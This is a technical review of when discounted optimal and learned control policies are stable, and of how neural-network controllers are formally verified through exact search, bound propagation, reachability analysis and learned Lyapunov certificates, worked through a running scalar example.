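A = [−0.97, 0; 3.88, 0.97], B = [2; −1], Q = diag(2, 3), R = 5.

The eigenvalues of A are −0.97 and 0.97, so the system returns to its target slowly without any control. At γ = 0 only the present cost counts, so the optimal policy does nothing and the loop is stable. For γ from 0.02 to 0.12, the optimal policy acts to reduce the next few costs and makes the loop unstable. Above 0.12 the loop is stable again. A small increase in γ can therefore destroy stability as well as restore it.

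| Test | Succeeds in the running example | Succeeds in the two-dimensional example |
|---|---|---|
| Q + (γ − 1)P ≻ 0 | γ above 0.75 | at no γ below 0.97 |
| KᵀRK + Q + (γ − 1)P ≻ 0 | γ above 1/3 | γ from 0.97 |
| γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q + (γ − 1)P ≻ 0 | γ above 1/3 | γ from 0.30 |
| Value function with a correction X | γ above 1/3 | γ below 0.02 or above 0.12 |

That paper introduces the test with the term γ²PBR⁻¹BᵀP. The proof assumes an eigenvalue of absolute value 1 or more and derives a contradiction from the Riccati equation, without constructing a Lyapunov function.

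The test with a correction is necessary and sufficient. The optimal loop is stable exactly when some symmetric matrix X satisfies γP + X ≻ 0 and

KᵀRK + Q + (γ − 1)P + X − (A + BK)ᵀX(A + BK) ≻ 0.

The Lyapunov function is then xᵀ(γP + X)x. X may be negative in some directions, unlike the corrections added in earlier work, which are never negative. But since X is otherwise free, finding it amounts to finding any quadratic Lyapunov function. Every stable linear loop has one, so the condition is exact, but it saves little work over the eigenvalue test when A and B are known.

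The range of stabilizing discount factors that the simpler tests miss depends on the system. In an example by Gaitsgory and colleagues, with two state variables and two inputs, the common test succeeds for γ above 0.846, V decreases along the loop for γ above 0.334, and the loop is stable for γ above 0.311. At γ = 0.334, V rises slightly from at least one state, although the loop is stable because both eigenvalues have absolute value 0.949, which is below 1.

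The common test is useful in practice because it needs only an upper bound on V. The cost of any known policy is such a bound, because the optimal cost cannot exceed it. In the running example, the policy u = −1.8x has cost 4.24x²/(1 − 0.04γ). This is below x²/(1 − γ) for γ above 0.772, which proves that the optimal policy is stable for those values of γ without solving the Riccati equation.

### Nonlinear systems

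The argument extends to nonlinear systems if V is at most a fixed multiple of the one-step cost. Gaitsgory and colleagues prove that the optimal policy makes the target asymptotically stable if the cost grows with the distance from the target and V(x) ≤ C · min over u of ℓ(x, u) for some C below 1/(1 − γ). Each step then multiplies V by at most (C − 1)/(Cγ), which is less than 1.

Some systems have no such C. Consider x⁺ = x + u³ with the cost x² + u². Moving the state by a distance d takes an action of size d^{1/3}, which costs d^{2/3}. Close to the target, this is far more than the x² per step that staying put costs. Without discounting, moving is still worthwhile because staying would cost x² at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy takes no action within about 0.17 of the target, and with γ = 0.99 it takes none within about 0.03.

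A general theorem can therefore guarantee only practical stability. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) assumes controllability and detectability conditions. It proves that, for any bounded set of starting states and any distance from the target, an optimal policy brings the state from that set to within that distance if γ is close enough to 1. Stronger assumptions give asymptotic stability. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a counterpart for random systems, which guarantees that the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood of the target.

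Actuator limits also restrict the states to which the argument applies. In the running example with |u| ≤ 1, no action can move the state from 1 closer to the target. Every step from there costs at least 1, and some cost more because the policy must either apply control or let the state grow, so V(1) > 1/(1 − γ). The test V(x) < x²/(1 − γ) therefore fails at and near ±1 for every γ between 0 and 1.

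### Policies that are not quite optimal

Training stops before it reaches the optimum, so in practice the stability of intermediate policies matters more than that of the optimal policy. Policy iteration, a standard method, alternates between computing the value function V of the current policy and replacing the policy with one that minimises ℓ(x, u) + γV(x⁺) in every state. In the running example without the actuator limit, the policy u = −0.9x multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step, but its discounted cost at γ = 0.8 is finite, at 56.6x². One iteration from this policy gives a policy that multiplies the state by 0.04 at each step.

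De Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues (2024), in *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs*, prove that this works more generally. The initial policy doesn't have to be stable, but its discounted cost must be finite. The paper gives a formula for the number of iterations after which every policy is stable. In the simplest case, the one-step cost is at least a times the squared distance from the target, and V is at most b times that squared distance. The theorem then requires γ to be above 1 − a/b, which is 0.764 in the running example.

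The unstable initial policy adds an upper limit on γ, because its cost must be finite. In one of the paper's examples, a nonlinear system has three state variables and two inputs, and the initial policy increases one state variable by a fifteenth at every step. The theorem applies for γ between 0.77 and 0.88, and at γ = 0.86 the formula gives 20 iterations. The formula can give many more iterations than necessary. It gives 22 for the scalar calculation above, where one was enough.

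When γ is too small, policy iteration can turn a stable policy into an unstable one. At γ = 0.2, one iteration from u = −1.8x lowers the discounted cost from 4.27x² to 2.41x², but the new policy multiplies the state by 1.08 at each step.

Value iteration, on which Q-learning is based, does not evaluate a policy in full. It starts from some function V₀ and repeatedly computes

V_{i+1}(x) = min over u of { ℓ(x, u) + γV_i(x⁺) }.

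When the program starts from the zero function in the running example with γ = 0.9, its successive policies multiply the state by 2, 1.05, 0.55 and 0.44. Only the last two are stable, so stability depends on when the program stops. Programs commonly stop when two successive functions differ by less than a constant. If the designer checks only states within 0.1 of the target and sets the constant to 0.01, the program stops after the first iteration, with a policy that never acts.

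Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2020), in *When to stop value iteration*, pointed out that nobody had established how this constant affects stability. They let the tolerance depend on the state, and in one example needed 91% fewer iterations than with a number fixed in advance. Their June 2026 follow-up, *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, adds discounting and nonzero initial functions. It proves that the program stops after finitely many iterations and that the final policy is stable if the tolerance is suitably small. A constant tolerance gives practical stability. Under further conditions, a tolerance proportional to the squared distance from the target can give exponential stability. Such a tolerance also allows the program to check the whole state space. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.5x² stops the program at the fourth policy.

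These results assume that the program computes every iteration exactly, which a neural network cannot do. In *Stability guarantees for nonlinear discrete-time systems controlled by approximate value iteration*, Postoyan, Granzotto and colleagues (2019) allow for errors in the value function, errors in the choice of action and errors from stopping early. They prove that local practical stability holds if the designer can make these errors as small as necessary, for example by adding neurons. Anyone who uses the theorem still has to bound the errors over the whole region of interest.

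### How much suboptimality stability can tolerate

A related result needs no knowledge of the training algorithm. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, split the one-step cost into a state cost Q(x) and an action cost. If the optimal value is at most C · Q(x), and the policy's cost exceeds the optimum by at most δ · Q(x) at every state, the policy is asymptotically stable whenever

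C + δ < 1/(1 − γ).

In the running example with γ = 0.9, any policy whose cost stays below 10x² by a fixed margin satisfies this condition, although the optimal cost is only 4.16x². For linear policies the true limit is 20x², the cost of u = −x, which leaves the state unchanged. The tolerance shrinks quickly as γ falls. At γ = 0.8 the theorem covers policies whose cost is up to 23% above the optimum, and at γ = 0.75 it covers none.

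The inequality has to hold at every state, and the average score from training does not establish that. The inequality also requires the policy to be exactly right at the target, where Q is zero. Gaitsgory and colleagues prove practical stability for policies with a small remaining error. If the optimal policy for γ = 0.9 has an error of 0.02 in its output, their theorem guarantees, with one choice of constants, a final distance of at most 0.15 from the target. The loop actually settles at a distance of 0.035.

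### Remedies when the optimum is unstable

The obvious remedy is to raise the discount factor γ, and several algorithms do so in stages during training. But problems with a large γ usually need more data, which is expensive to collect on a physical robot.

Westenbroek and colleagues instead keep γ small and change the cost. They add the term W(x⁺) − W(x), where W is an approximate control Lyapunov function, a function that some admissible action can decrease from every state other than the target. The added term rewards that decrease immediately. In the running example at γ = 0.2, adding it with W(x) = x² reduces the multiplier of the optimal loop from 1.38 to 0.81. The scale of W also matters, because with W(x) = 0.4x², which some action can decrease from the same states, the multiplier is 1.05 and the loop is still unstable.

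This term can change the optimal policy only because it has no discount factor. If it were γW(x⁺) − W(x), successive terms would cancel in the discounted sum, leaving only −W(x₀), as long as the discounted value of W tends to zero. Since −W(x₀) does not depend on the policy, the optimal policy would stay the same.

The method worked on two physical robots. For a four-legged Unitree A1, Westenbroek and colleagues derived W from a crude linear model and learned a precise tracking controller from five minutes of robot data. To swing up a pole on a cart, they used the value function learned in simulation as W and needed a single ten-second trajectory from the real system. These results support the claim about data, but they do not prove that the resulting control loops are stable, because W was only approximate in both cases.

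If the model is linear and known, the designer can require stability directly. De Brusse and colleagues (2025) modify policy iteration so that each new policy is a weighted mix of the old policy and the usual improved one, with the weight on the improved policy small enough to keep the loop stable. The cost never rises from one iteration to the next. For the step from u = −1.8x at γ = 0.2, any weight below 0.91 on the improved policy would keep the loop stable.

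Since the unconstrained optimum is unstable, the iterations tend towards the edge of stability. In the running example at γ = 0.2, the cost of a stable linear policy can get arbitrarily close to 2.5x², but only as its multiplier approaches 1. Requiring a multiplier of at most 0.9 leaves some margin for model errors but raises the cost to 2.64x², about 18% above the unstable optimum.

The same paper also uses convex optimisation to find a stable policy close to the optimal one. In its two-dimensional example, this raised the cost by less than 0.1% at every γ. An alternative that minimises a bound on the cost from one given start raised the cost by up to 30%. A stable policy can therefore have almost the same cost as the optimal one, but the scalar example shows that this is not always so.

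### Whether a γ close to 1 is enough

Practitioners rarely use values of γ such as 0.2, and a typical value is 0.99. For linear systems that satisfy the usual conditions, the optimal policy is always stable when γ is close enough to 1. In the three linear examples above, it is stable at every γ above 1/3.

How close is close enough depends on the length of a time step, however. The running example is the forward Euler approximation of ẋ = x + u with a step of one second. With a step of h seconds it becomes

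x⁺ = x + h(x + u),

and repeating the calculation with the cost x² + u² shows that the optimal policy is stable only for γ above 1/(1 + 2h). This threshold is 0.33 for one-second steps, 0.980 at 100 steps per second and 0.998 at 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the optimal policy is stable at 100 steps per second. At 1,000 steps per second, it lets the state grow about 2.4-fold every second.

A designer who makes a controller run faster should therefore raise γ to keep the discount per second the same. A γ of 0.99 at 100 steps per second is equivalent to a γ of about 0.999 at 1,000 steps per second.

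## Checking single decisions and finite stretches of time

Marzari and colleagues distinguish step-wise checks of a trained policy, which examine the network alone, from multi-step checks, which examine the closed loop. A step-wise check determines whether any state in a given region makes the network output a forbidden action, and it needs no model of the system. A multi-step check determines whether any trajectory from a given set of starting states violates the requirement, so it needs the dynamics as well. Step-wise tools are more mature, but their results are weaker evidence that the system is safe.

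### A network that passes and a loop that fails

The policy u = −sat(1.8x) satisfies the rule "if x ≥ 0.5, then u ≤ −0.9", because u is exactly −0.9 at x = 0.5 and no higher for any larger x. But from x = 1.2 the state leaves the constraint set in two steps, because even the policy's full force is too weak there. The rule does not depend on the dynamics, so the policy would still satisfy it if the system tripled the state at each step instead of doubling it. The state would then leave the constraint set from x = 0.9 in a single step.

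A network can also fail a step-wise check even when the loop is safe. For example, the network violates the stricter rule "if x ≥ 0.5, then u ≤ −0.95" at x = 0.5, but the state still converges to the target from there.

Step-wise checks suit requirements on individual decisions. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor reading within the noise limits. Another example is the requirement that a network never request more force than the actuator can deliver.

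### Exact search

A ReLU neuron is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs 0. If we fix the state of every neuron, the network becomes linear. Finding an input in the region that gives a forbidden output is then a linear program, which computers solve quickly. An exact search covers all the combinations of active and inactive neurons.

The policy in the running example is the network

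u = −ReLU(1.8x + 1) + ReLU(1.8x − 1) + 1.

For x ≥ 0.5 the first neuron is active, which leaves two cases. If the second neuron is inactive, u = −1.8x, which exceeds −0.9 only for x below 0.5, outside the region. If it is active, u = −1, which is below −0.9. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the rule holds.

With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a family of 45 networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLU neurons and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. The solver in *Reluplex* (2017) nevertheless proved several properties of these networks, because it postpones the splitting. It first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the ReLU constraints. If the solution satisfies those constraints too, it is a counterexample. Otherwise the solver tries to repair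 the neurons whose inputs and outputs do not match. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), it splits a neuron into active and inactive cases only after repairing it a set number of times, and it backtracks when a case contains no solution.

### Why exact search can be slow

*Reluplex* also stated that the question is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof and repaired them. They show that the problem is in NP by guessing which neurons are active and solving the linear program that remains. Guessing a counterexample and testing it is not enough, because its numbers might take too long to write down.

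The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a network. Let a, b and c be inputs that are 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is then 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise, so it computes "a or b or c". A network can add up such outputs for all the clauses of a formula. Asking whether the sum can equal the number of clauses amounts to asking whether some assignment makes the whole formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem. The inputs of a real network can take values between 0 and 1, however, and the original proof did not exclude these correctly. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and one output. It becomes polynomial if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit.

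The difficulty of checking a network also depends on its number of inputs, which for a policy is usually the number of state variables. A network with d inputs and n neurons in each of ℓ − 1 hidden layers has at most on the order of n^{(ℓ−1)d} linear pieces. For 12 inputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons, this bound is about 10⁶⁵. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that going through all the pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which roughly means that the logic problem above takes exponential time. These results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but trained networks are often much easier to check than the worst case.

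### Over-approximation

The alternative is to compute a set that contains every output the network can produce for the region, and possibly some others. If the set contains no forbidden outputs, the rule holds. If every output in the set is forbidden, the rule is false, because every input in the region violates it. If only some are forbidden, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce those outputs.

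The survey's Definition 2 is misleading on this point. Under it, the policy violates the property exactly when the over-approximation lies inside the forbidden set, so a partial overlap would count as no violation. Suppose a program computes that u lies between −2.7 and 0.8 for x from 0.5 to 1.5. The rule u ≤ −0.9 forbids outputs above −0.9, and the rule u ≤ −0.95 forbids outputs above −0.95. The computed interval is not contained in either forbidden set, so under the definition the policy would violate neither rule, although it does break u ≤ −0.95.

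That interval comes from the simplest method, interval bound propagation, which computes a range for each neuron and combines the ranges. The first neuron outputs between 1.9 and 3.7 and the second between 0 and 1.7, so the method's upper bound on u is −1.9 + 1.7 + 1 = 0.8. The true maximum is −0.9. The bound is too high because the method combines the first neuron's output at x = 0.5 with the second neuron's output at x = 1.5.

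Linear bound propagation avoids most of this error by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a widely used verifier does this. If a neuron's input z can range from a < 0 to b > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a)

for any α between 0 and 1. The program starts at the output and replaces each neuron by one of its lines, working back layer by layer until only x remains. In the example, the upper line for the second neuron is 1.7x − 0.85, and the first neuron is exactly 1.8x + 1. Substituting both gives

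u ≤ −(1.8x + 1) + (1.7x − 0.85) + 1 = −0.1x − 0.85.

The largest value of this bound on the region is −0.9, at x = 0.5, which proves that the rule holds. One such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

### Splitting the region

Linear bounds can still be too loose. Suppose the requirement is that |u| ≤ 1 for every allowed state, from −1.5 to 1.5. Interval propagation bounds |u| by 2.7, and linear bounds with the best choice of α give 1.54, so neither proves the requirement. If the program splits the region at 0, only one neuron can switch between active and inactive in each half, and linear bounds give exactly 1, which proves it.

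Branch-and-bound automates this process. The program bounds the output on a region, discards the region if the bound proves the property, and otherwise cuts it in two and repeats on each half. Li and colleagues describe a verifier that first searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries a single pass of linear bounds, and only then starts splitting. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out, it returns "unknown". A property that holds with some margin will pass once the pieces are small enough, but the program may keep splitting forever on a property that holds with no margin.

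Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead a vertical collision avoidance network to a forbidden output. PREMAP, which approximates this set, covered 91% of it in 13 seconds.

### Reachability over several steps

To check the closed loop, a program can compute the set of states that the loop can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Let R₀ be the starting set. Each later set is

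R_{k+1} = all the states f(x, π(x)) with x in R_k.

The exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the program uses larger sets that contain them. If none of the larger sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe up to the horizon. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) also verifies that the loop reaches a goal region by checking that the last set lies inside it.

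Over-approximation errors can grow quickly because each step starts from the enlarged set of the previous one. In the running example, if the starting state x is between 0.4 and 0.5, the term 2x is between 0.8 and 1, and the action is between −0.9 and −0.72. Adding these ranges as if state and action were independent gives a next state between −0.1 and 0.28. The true next state is x⁺ = 0.2x, which is between 0.08 and 0.1. Repeating the calculation gives the following sets.

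| Step | True states | State and action treated as independent | Width of the interval on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.08 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.016 to 0.02 | −0.70 to 0.74 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.0032 to 0.004 | −2.41 to 2.48 | 4.89 |

After three steps the interval extends beyond the limits of ±1.5, although every true state is within 0.004 of the target. The calculation multiplies the interval's width by 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 at each of the first two steps, while the real loop multiplies it by 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. The upper limit of 0.28 comes from combining the state 0.5 with the weaker push that the policy applies at 0.4. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, remark that this approach essentially treats the network as an adversary, since it allows the worst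 action at every state.

Linear bounds remove the error if the program keeps them as functions of x. Between 0.4 and 0.5 both neurons have a fixed state, so the upper and lower bounds on the action are both −1.8x. If the program substitutes this into the dynamics before computing any range, it gets x⁺ = 2x − 1.8x = 0.2x and obtains the true sets at every step.

If the region includes the kink at 5/9, the upper and lower bounds differ and the choice of α matters. For states from 0.4 to 0.9, α = 1 gives a lower bound of −0.2 on the next state, while α = 0 gives 0.08, which is the exact minimum.

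Everett and colleagues used this method for linear dynamics with a neural-network policy. Combined with splitting, it gave bounds about five times tighter than an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, in 1/150 of the time. They also applied it to a system with 270 state variables. Jafarpour and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear dynamics by bounding the system's derivatives, and tested it on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

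With several state variables, enclosing the result in a box after each step adds a further error. Suppose a loop rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees per step. The true set keeps its size, but the smallest box around it after one step is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates that larger box, so the error compounds, and after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set. Many tools therefore use more flexible shapes, or polynomials that express the current state in terms of the starting state.

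### What splitting costs

Splitting the starting set also reduces these errors, but it can take much more computation than using better bounds. If the program treats state and action as independent in the example above, splitting the starting interval into two halves is enough to keep the third set within ±1.5. For ten steps, it would need about 21,000 pieces, whereas linear bounds need only one.

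The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for the grids in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. With twelve variables, cutting each side of a box in half gives 4,096 smaller boxes. A program can save work by cutting only the sides that affect the result most.

A reachability check covers only the time up to its horizon, no matter how many pieces it uses, so a claim about unlimited time still needs an invariant set or another certificate.

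### Results from the 2026 competition

Marzari and colleagues describe the lack of standard benchmarks for multi-step checks as an open problem. An annual competition for neural-network control systems, now in its eighth edition, partly fills this gap. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. The table shows most of the benchmarks and three of the tools. Times are for successful proofs, with the number of pieces in brackets where reported. A dash means the report lists no result.

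| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 s, 20 steps | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s (12) |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s, 50 steps | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s, 30 steps | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s, 50 steps | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s (21) |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 1 s, 20 steps | unknown | 67 s (225) | 825 s (72) |
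| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s, 30 steps | 412 s | 135 s (640) | unknown |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s, 30 steps | 2.3 s | 22 s (25) | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s, 50 steps | 33 s | 3,466 s (1,024) | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s, 40 steps | unknown | – | unknown |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s, 500 steps | smaller start only | unknown | – |

The quadrotor results depended heavily on the method. CORA, which represents sets by flexible shapes called polynomial zonotopes, needed about half a minute. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour with 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers narrowed the starting ranges of six variables to a hundredth of their width, leaving 10⁻¹² of the original volume.

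Training can make a policy easier to check. In the navigation task, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA verified the robust controller, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points, about 180 times faster than the standard one.

Two benchmarks remained unsolved for their full starting sets. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA verified it only with each starting range narrowed to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the starting set's volume. In the docking task, a spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, but the narrow margin probably contributes too. The highest starting speed is 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403. JuliaReach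 did verify the benchmark with the starting velocities halved.

The tools also disproved some claims. In the airplane benchmark, which has 12 state variables, all three tools in the table found a trajectory that violates the requirement. Rounding and integration errors could cause an apparent violation in a simulation, so CORA and JuliaReach recompute the trajectory with guaranteed error bounds.

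The verified systems are still small. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The tools solved essentially the same benchmarks as in 2025, although JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

A successful result can also cover less than the benchmark's full claim. For the unicycle, JuliaReach treats the disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover disturbances that change over time. In a collision-avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations at each step, but the tools fixed the choice by a rule, such as always taking the middle value. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller updates its action continuously, and it found a violation in the pendulum benchmark under this assumption. The other three tools had verified that benchmark for a controller that updates every 0.05 seconds.

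## Proving safety and stability for unlimited time with Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov or barrier function can prove stability or safety for all time, whereas a reachability check over 50 steps covers only those steps. Researchers usually don't know such a function in advance for a trained policy, so they train a second neural network as a candidate and then try to prove that it satisfies the Lyapunov or barrier conditions at every state in a suitable region.

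### A certificate worked by hand

For the running example with the policy u = −sat(1.8x), take V(x) = x² as the candidate Lyapunov function. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, so only its change over one step remains to be checked:

D(x) = V(x⁺) − V(x).

The closed loop has three linear pieces.

- For |x| ≤ 5/9, x⁺ = 0.2x and D = 0.04x² − x² = −0.96x².
- For x ≥ 5/9, x⁺ = 2x − 1 and D = (2x − 1)² − x² = (3x − 1)(x − 1).
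- For x ≤ −5/9, the same formula holds with |x| in place of x.

On the inner piece, D is negative except at 0. On the outer pieces, 3|x| − 1 is at least 2/3, so D has the same sign as |x| − 1. V therefore decreases when 0 < |x| < 1, stays the same at ±1 and increases beyond. Every interval [−b, b] with b below 1 is a sublevel set of V (a set of the form V ≤ c), so every trajectory that starts strictly between −1 and 1 converges to the target.

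The proof has little room for error near the target and near ±1, because D rises to 0 at those points from its minimum of −1/3 at |x| = 2/3. A designer can avoid the difficulty at ±1 by claiming a slightly smaller region. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) requires V to fall by a fixed fraction at every step. In the running example, a fraction of 10% is possible for |x| up to 0.951. The difficulty at the target is unavoidable, because D is zero there for every Lyapunov function.

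### Training a candidate

With several state variables and a neural-network policy, guessing V rarely works. A training program instead draws sample states and adjusts the weights of V to reduce a loss that penalises violations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use the penalty

max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ)

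for each sample, where δ is a desired margin. The penalty is zero when V falls by at least δ. For systems in continuous time, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, add up three penalties, for a nonzero value at the target, for negative values elsewhere and for a positive rate of change. They smooth the penalties slightly, so that samples that barely pass still push the weights in the right direction.

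The form of the network can guarantee some of the conditions. Yang and colleagues write V, with the target at 0, as

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

where φ is a network, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights are. They also subtract the policy network's output at the target from its output everywhere, which makes the target an exact equilibrium. In the running example, this would remove the steady-state error that a bias of 0.02 causes.

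Ledesma Martin and Pauli also test the form V(x) = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where the network G multiplies the distance between any two inputs by a factor between μ and ν. V therefore lies between ½μ²|x|² and ½ν²|x|². The designer chooses μ and ν, and their ratio limits how elongated the sublevel sets of V can be.

Training V and the policy together from random weights often fails because the initial policy may be unstable, in which case no valid V exists. Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the policy to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, then train V for this fixed policy, and finally train both together.

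The loss also needs a term for the size of the region, since training could otherwise satisfy the conditions by shrinking the region to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues pick states they want the region {V < ρ} to include and penalise each one by how much V/ρ exceeds 1 there.

### What a low loss leaves open

A loss of zero proves the conditions only at the sampled states. Suppose training in the running example produces the policy u = −sat(3.2x) with V(x) = x², and the sampled states are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They move to −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so V falls at all three. But the state 0.1 moves to −0.12, then to 0.144 and then to −0.173. The policy pushes too hard near the target, and the state keeps oscillating around it.

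More samples make such a gap less likely but can't rule it out unless something limits how much D can change between them. A Lipschitz constant L gives this limit, because |D(x) − D(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y in the region. If D is at most −m at every grid point and every state is within r of a grid point, then D is at most −m + Lr everywhere, so a margin m greater than Lr guarantees that D is negative throughout the region. On a grid with spacing s in n dimensions, r is s√n/2. This is at most s when n ≤ 4, so a margin greater than Ls is enough in those dimensions.

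For V(x) = x² and the original policy, L is 2 between −1 and 1. With a spacing of 0.01, no state is more than 0.005 from a grid point, so the check needs a margin of more than 0.01. The check proves that V decreases for |x| from 0.105 to 0.995, but fails near the target and near ±1, where the margin shrinks to zero.

That grid has about 200 points. With 200 points per dimension, a system with four state variables needs 1.6 billion grid points and one with six needs 64 trillion. A smaller Lipschitz constant would allow a coarser grid. It also makes other verification methods easier, so Yang and colleagues penalise large weights during training.

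### Searching for counterexamples

Most methods use counterexample-guided synthesis, in which a program trains a candidate, searches the region for states that violate the conditions, adds these states to the training samples and repeats.

For the policy u = −sat(3.2x), the search would look for the state with the highest D, which is x = 0.3125 (or its mirror image). This state moves to −0.375, so V rises by 0.043. With 0.3125 among the samples, the loss is positive, and training lowers the gain until V falls there, which happens as soon as the gain is below 3. Any gain between 1 and 3 makes V decrease for all 0 < |x| < 1, so the next search finds no counterexample.

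Gradient ascent searches for violations quickly by starting from random states and moving towards higher D, but it can miss some. A complete verifier would eventually find any violation, but it can take hours. Earlier methods ran complete verifiers in every round. Yang and colleagues use only gradient ascent during training and run the verifier afterwards. Yarbrough and colleagues run their full verifier every round, because it is fast and returns a counterexample from each faulty part of the region. For an early candidate on the Lorenz system, a standard model with three state variables, it found the first counterexample in about 2 seconds and 221 in 12 seconds.

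Counterexamples become harder to find as the candidate improves. For a two-joint robot arm, Yarbrough and colleagues tested a late candidate that violated the conditions in only one small part of the region. Their program found the violation in 13 seconds. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which begins with a gradient search, took 53 minutes, and a third tool, Vibecheck, did not find it within an hour. A gradient search that finds no violation is therefore weak evidence that the candidate is valid.

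### Training on verified bounds

A candidate can also be valid but too hard to verify. Training on the verifier's bounds instead of on samples can avoid this. The program divides the region into boxes, computes an upper bound on D over each box and adjusts the weights to push these bounds below zero.

In the running example, if x is in the box from 0.6 to 0.8, the next state lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so V(x⁺) is at most 0.36 and V(x) is at least 0.36. Simple interval arithmetic therefore gives an upper bound of 0 on D, although the true maximum is −0.28. Splitting the box at 0.7 gives bounds of −0.20 and −0.13, which prove the decrease. A loss based on such bounds penalises loose bounds as well as real violations, so training favours functions that are easy to verify.

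Li and colleagues point out that linear bound propagation is differentiable, so a training program can calculate how each weight affects the bound. If every box has a negative bound when training ends, these bounds already form a proof, apart from rounding errors.

The boxes must be smaller where the margin is small. With interval arithmetic, each box between 0.6 and 1 can cover just under half of the remaining distance to 1. Nine boxes are enough to cover the range from 0.6 to 0.999, but no finite number of boxes can reach 1.

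### A verified box is not a region of attraction

Verifiers usually work on boxes. Showing that V decreases everywhere in a box does not prove that all trajectories from the box converge, because a trajectory can leave the box and reach unchecked states.

One of the systems that Yarbrough and colleagues verify is

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂,

on the box where both variables lie between −10 and 10. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ at first grows at a rate of 90 and peaks at about 8,100 before it falls. The trajectory does return, because the system is globally stable, but a function that someone has checked only on the box cannot prove this.

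In mechanical systems generally, no box of position and velocity limits around a resting point is invariant, because a state at the upper position limit with a positive velocity leaves the box immediately.

The usual remedy is to claim the guarantee only for a sublevel set of V that lies inside the box. In discrete time, the designer must also rule out a jump out of the box to a distant state where V is small again. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do this with a larger outer box that contains every state reachable in one step from the verified box. They compute the minimum of V between the two boxes and claim the guarantee only for states in the verified box where V is below that minimum. No trajectory from these states can land between the boxes, because V would have to rise.

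This remedy often excludes more states than necessary. Suppose a closed-loop system rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10% at each step. Let V(x) = |x|², and consider the box where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. V decreases from every state except the origin, but the corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.27), outside the box. The largest sublevel set of V inside the box is a disc that covers 79% of it.

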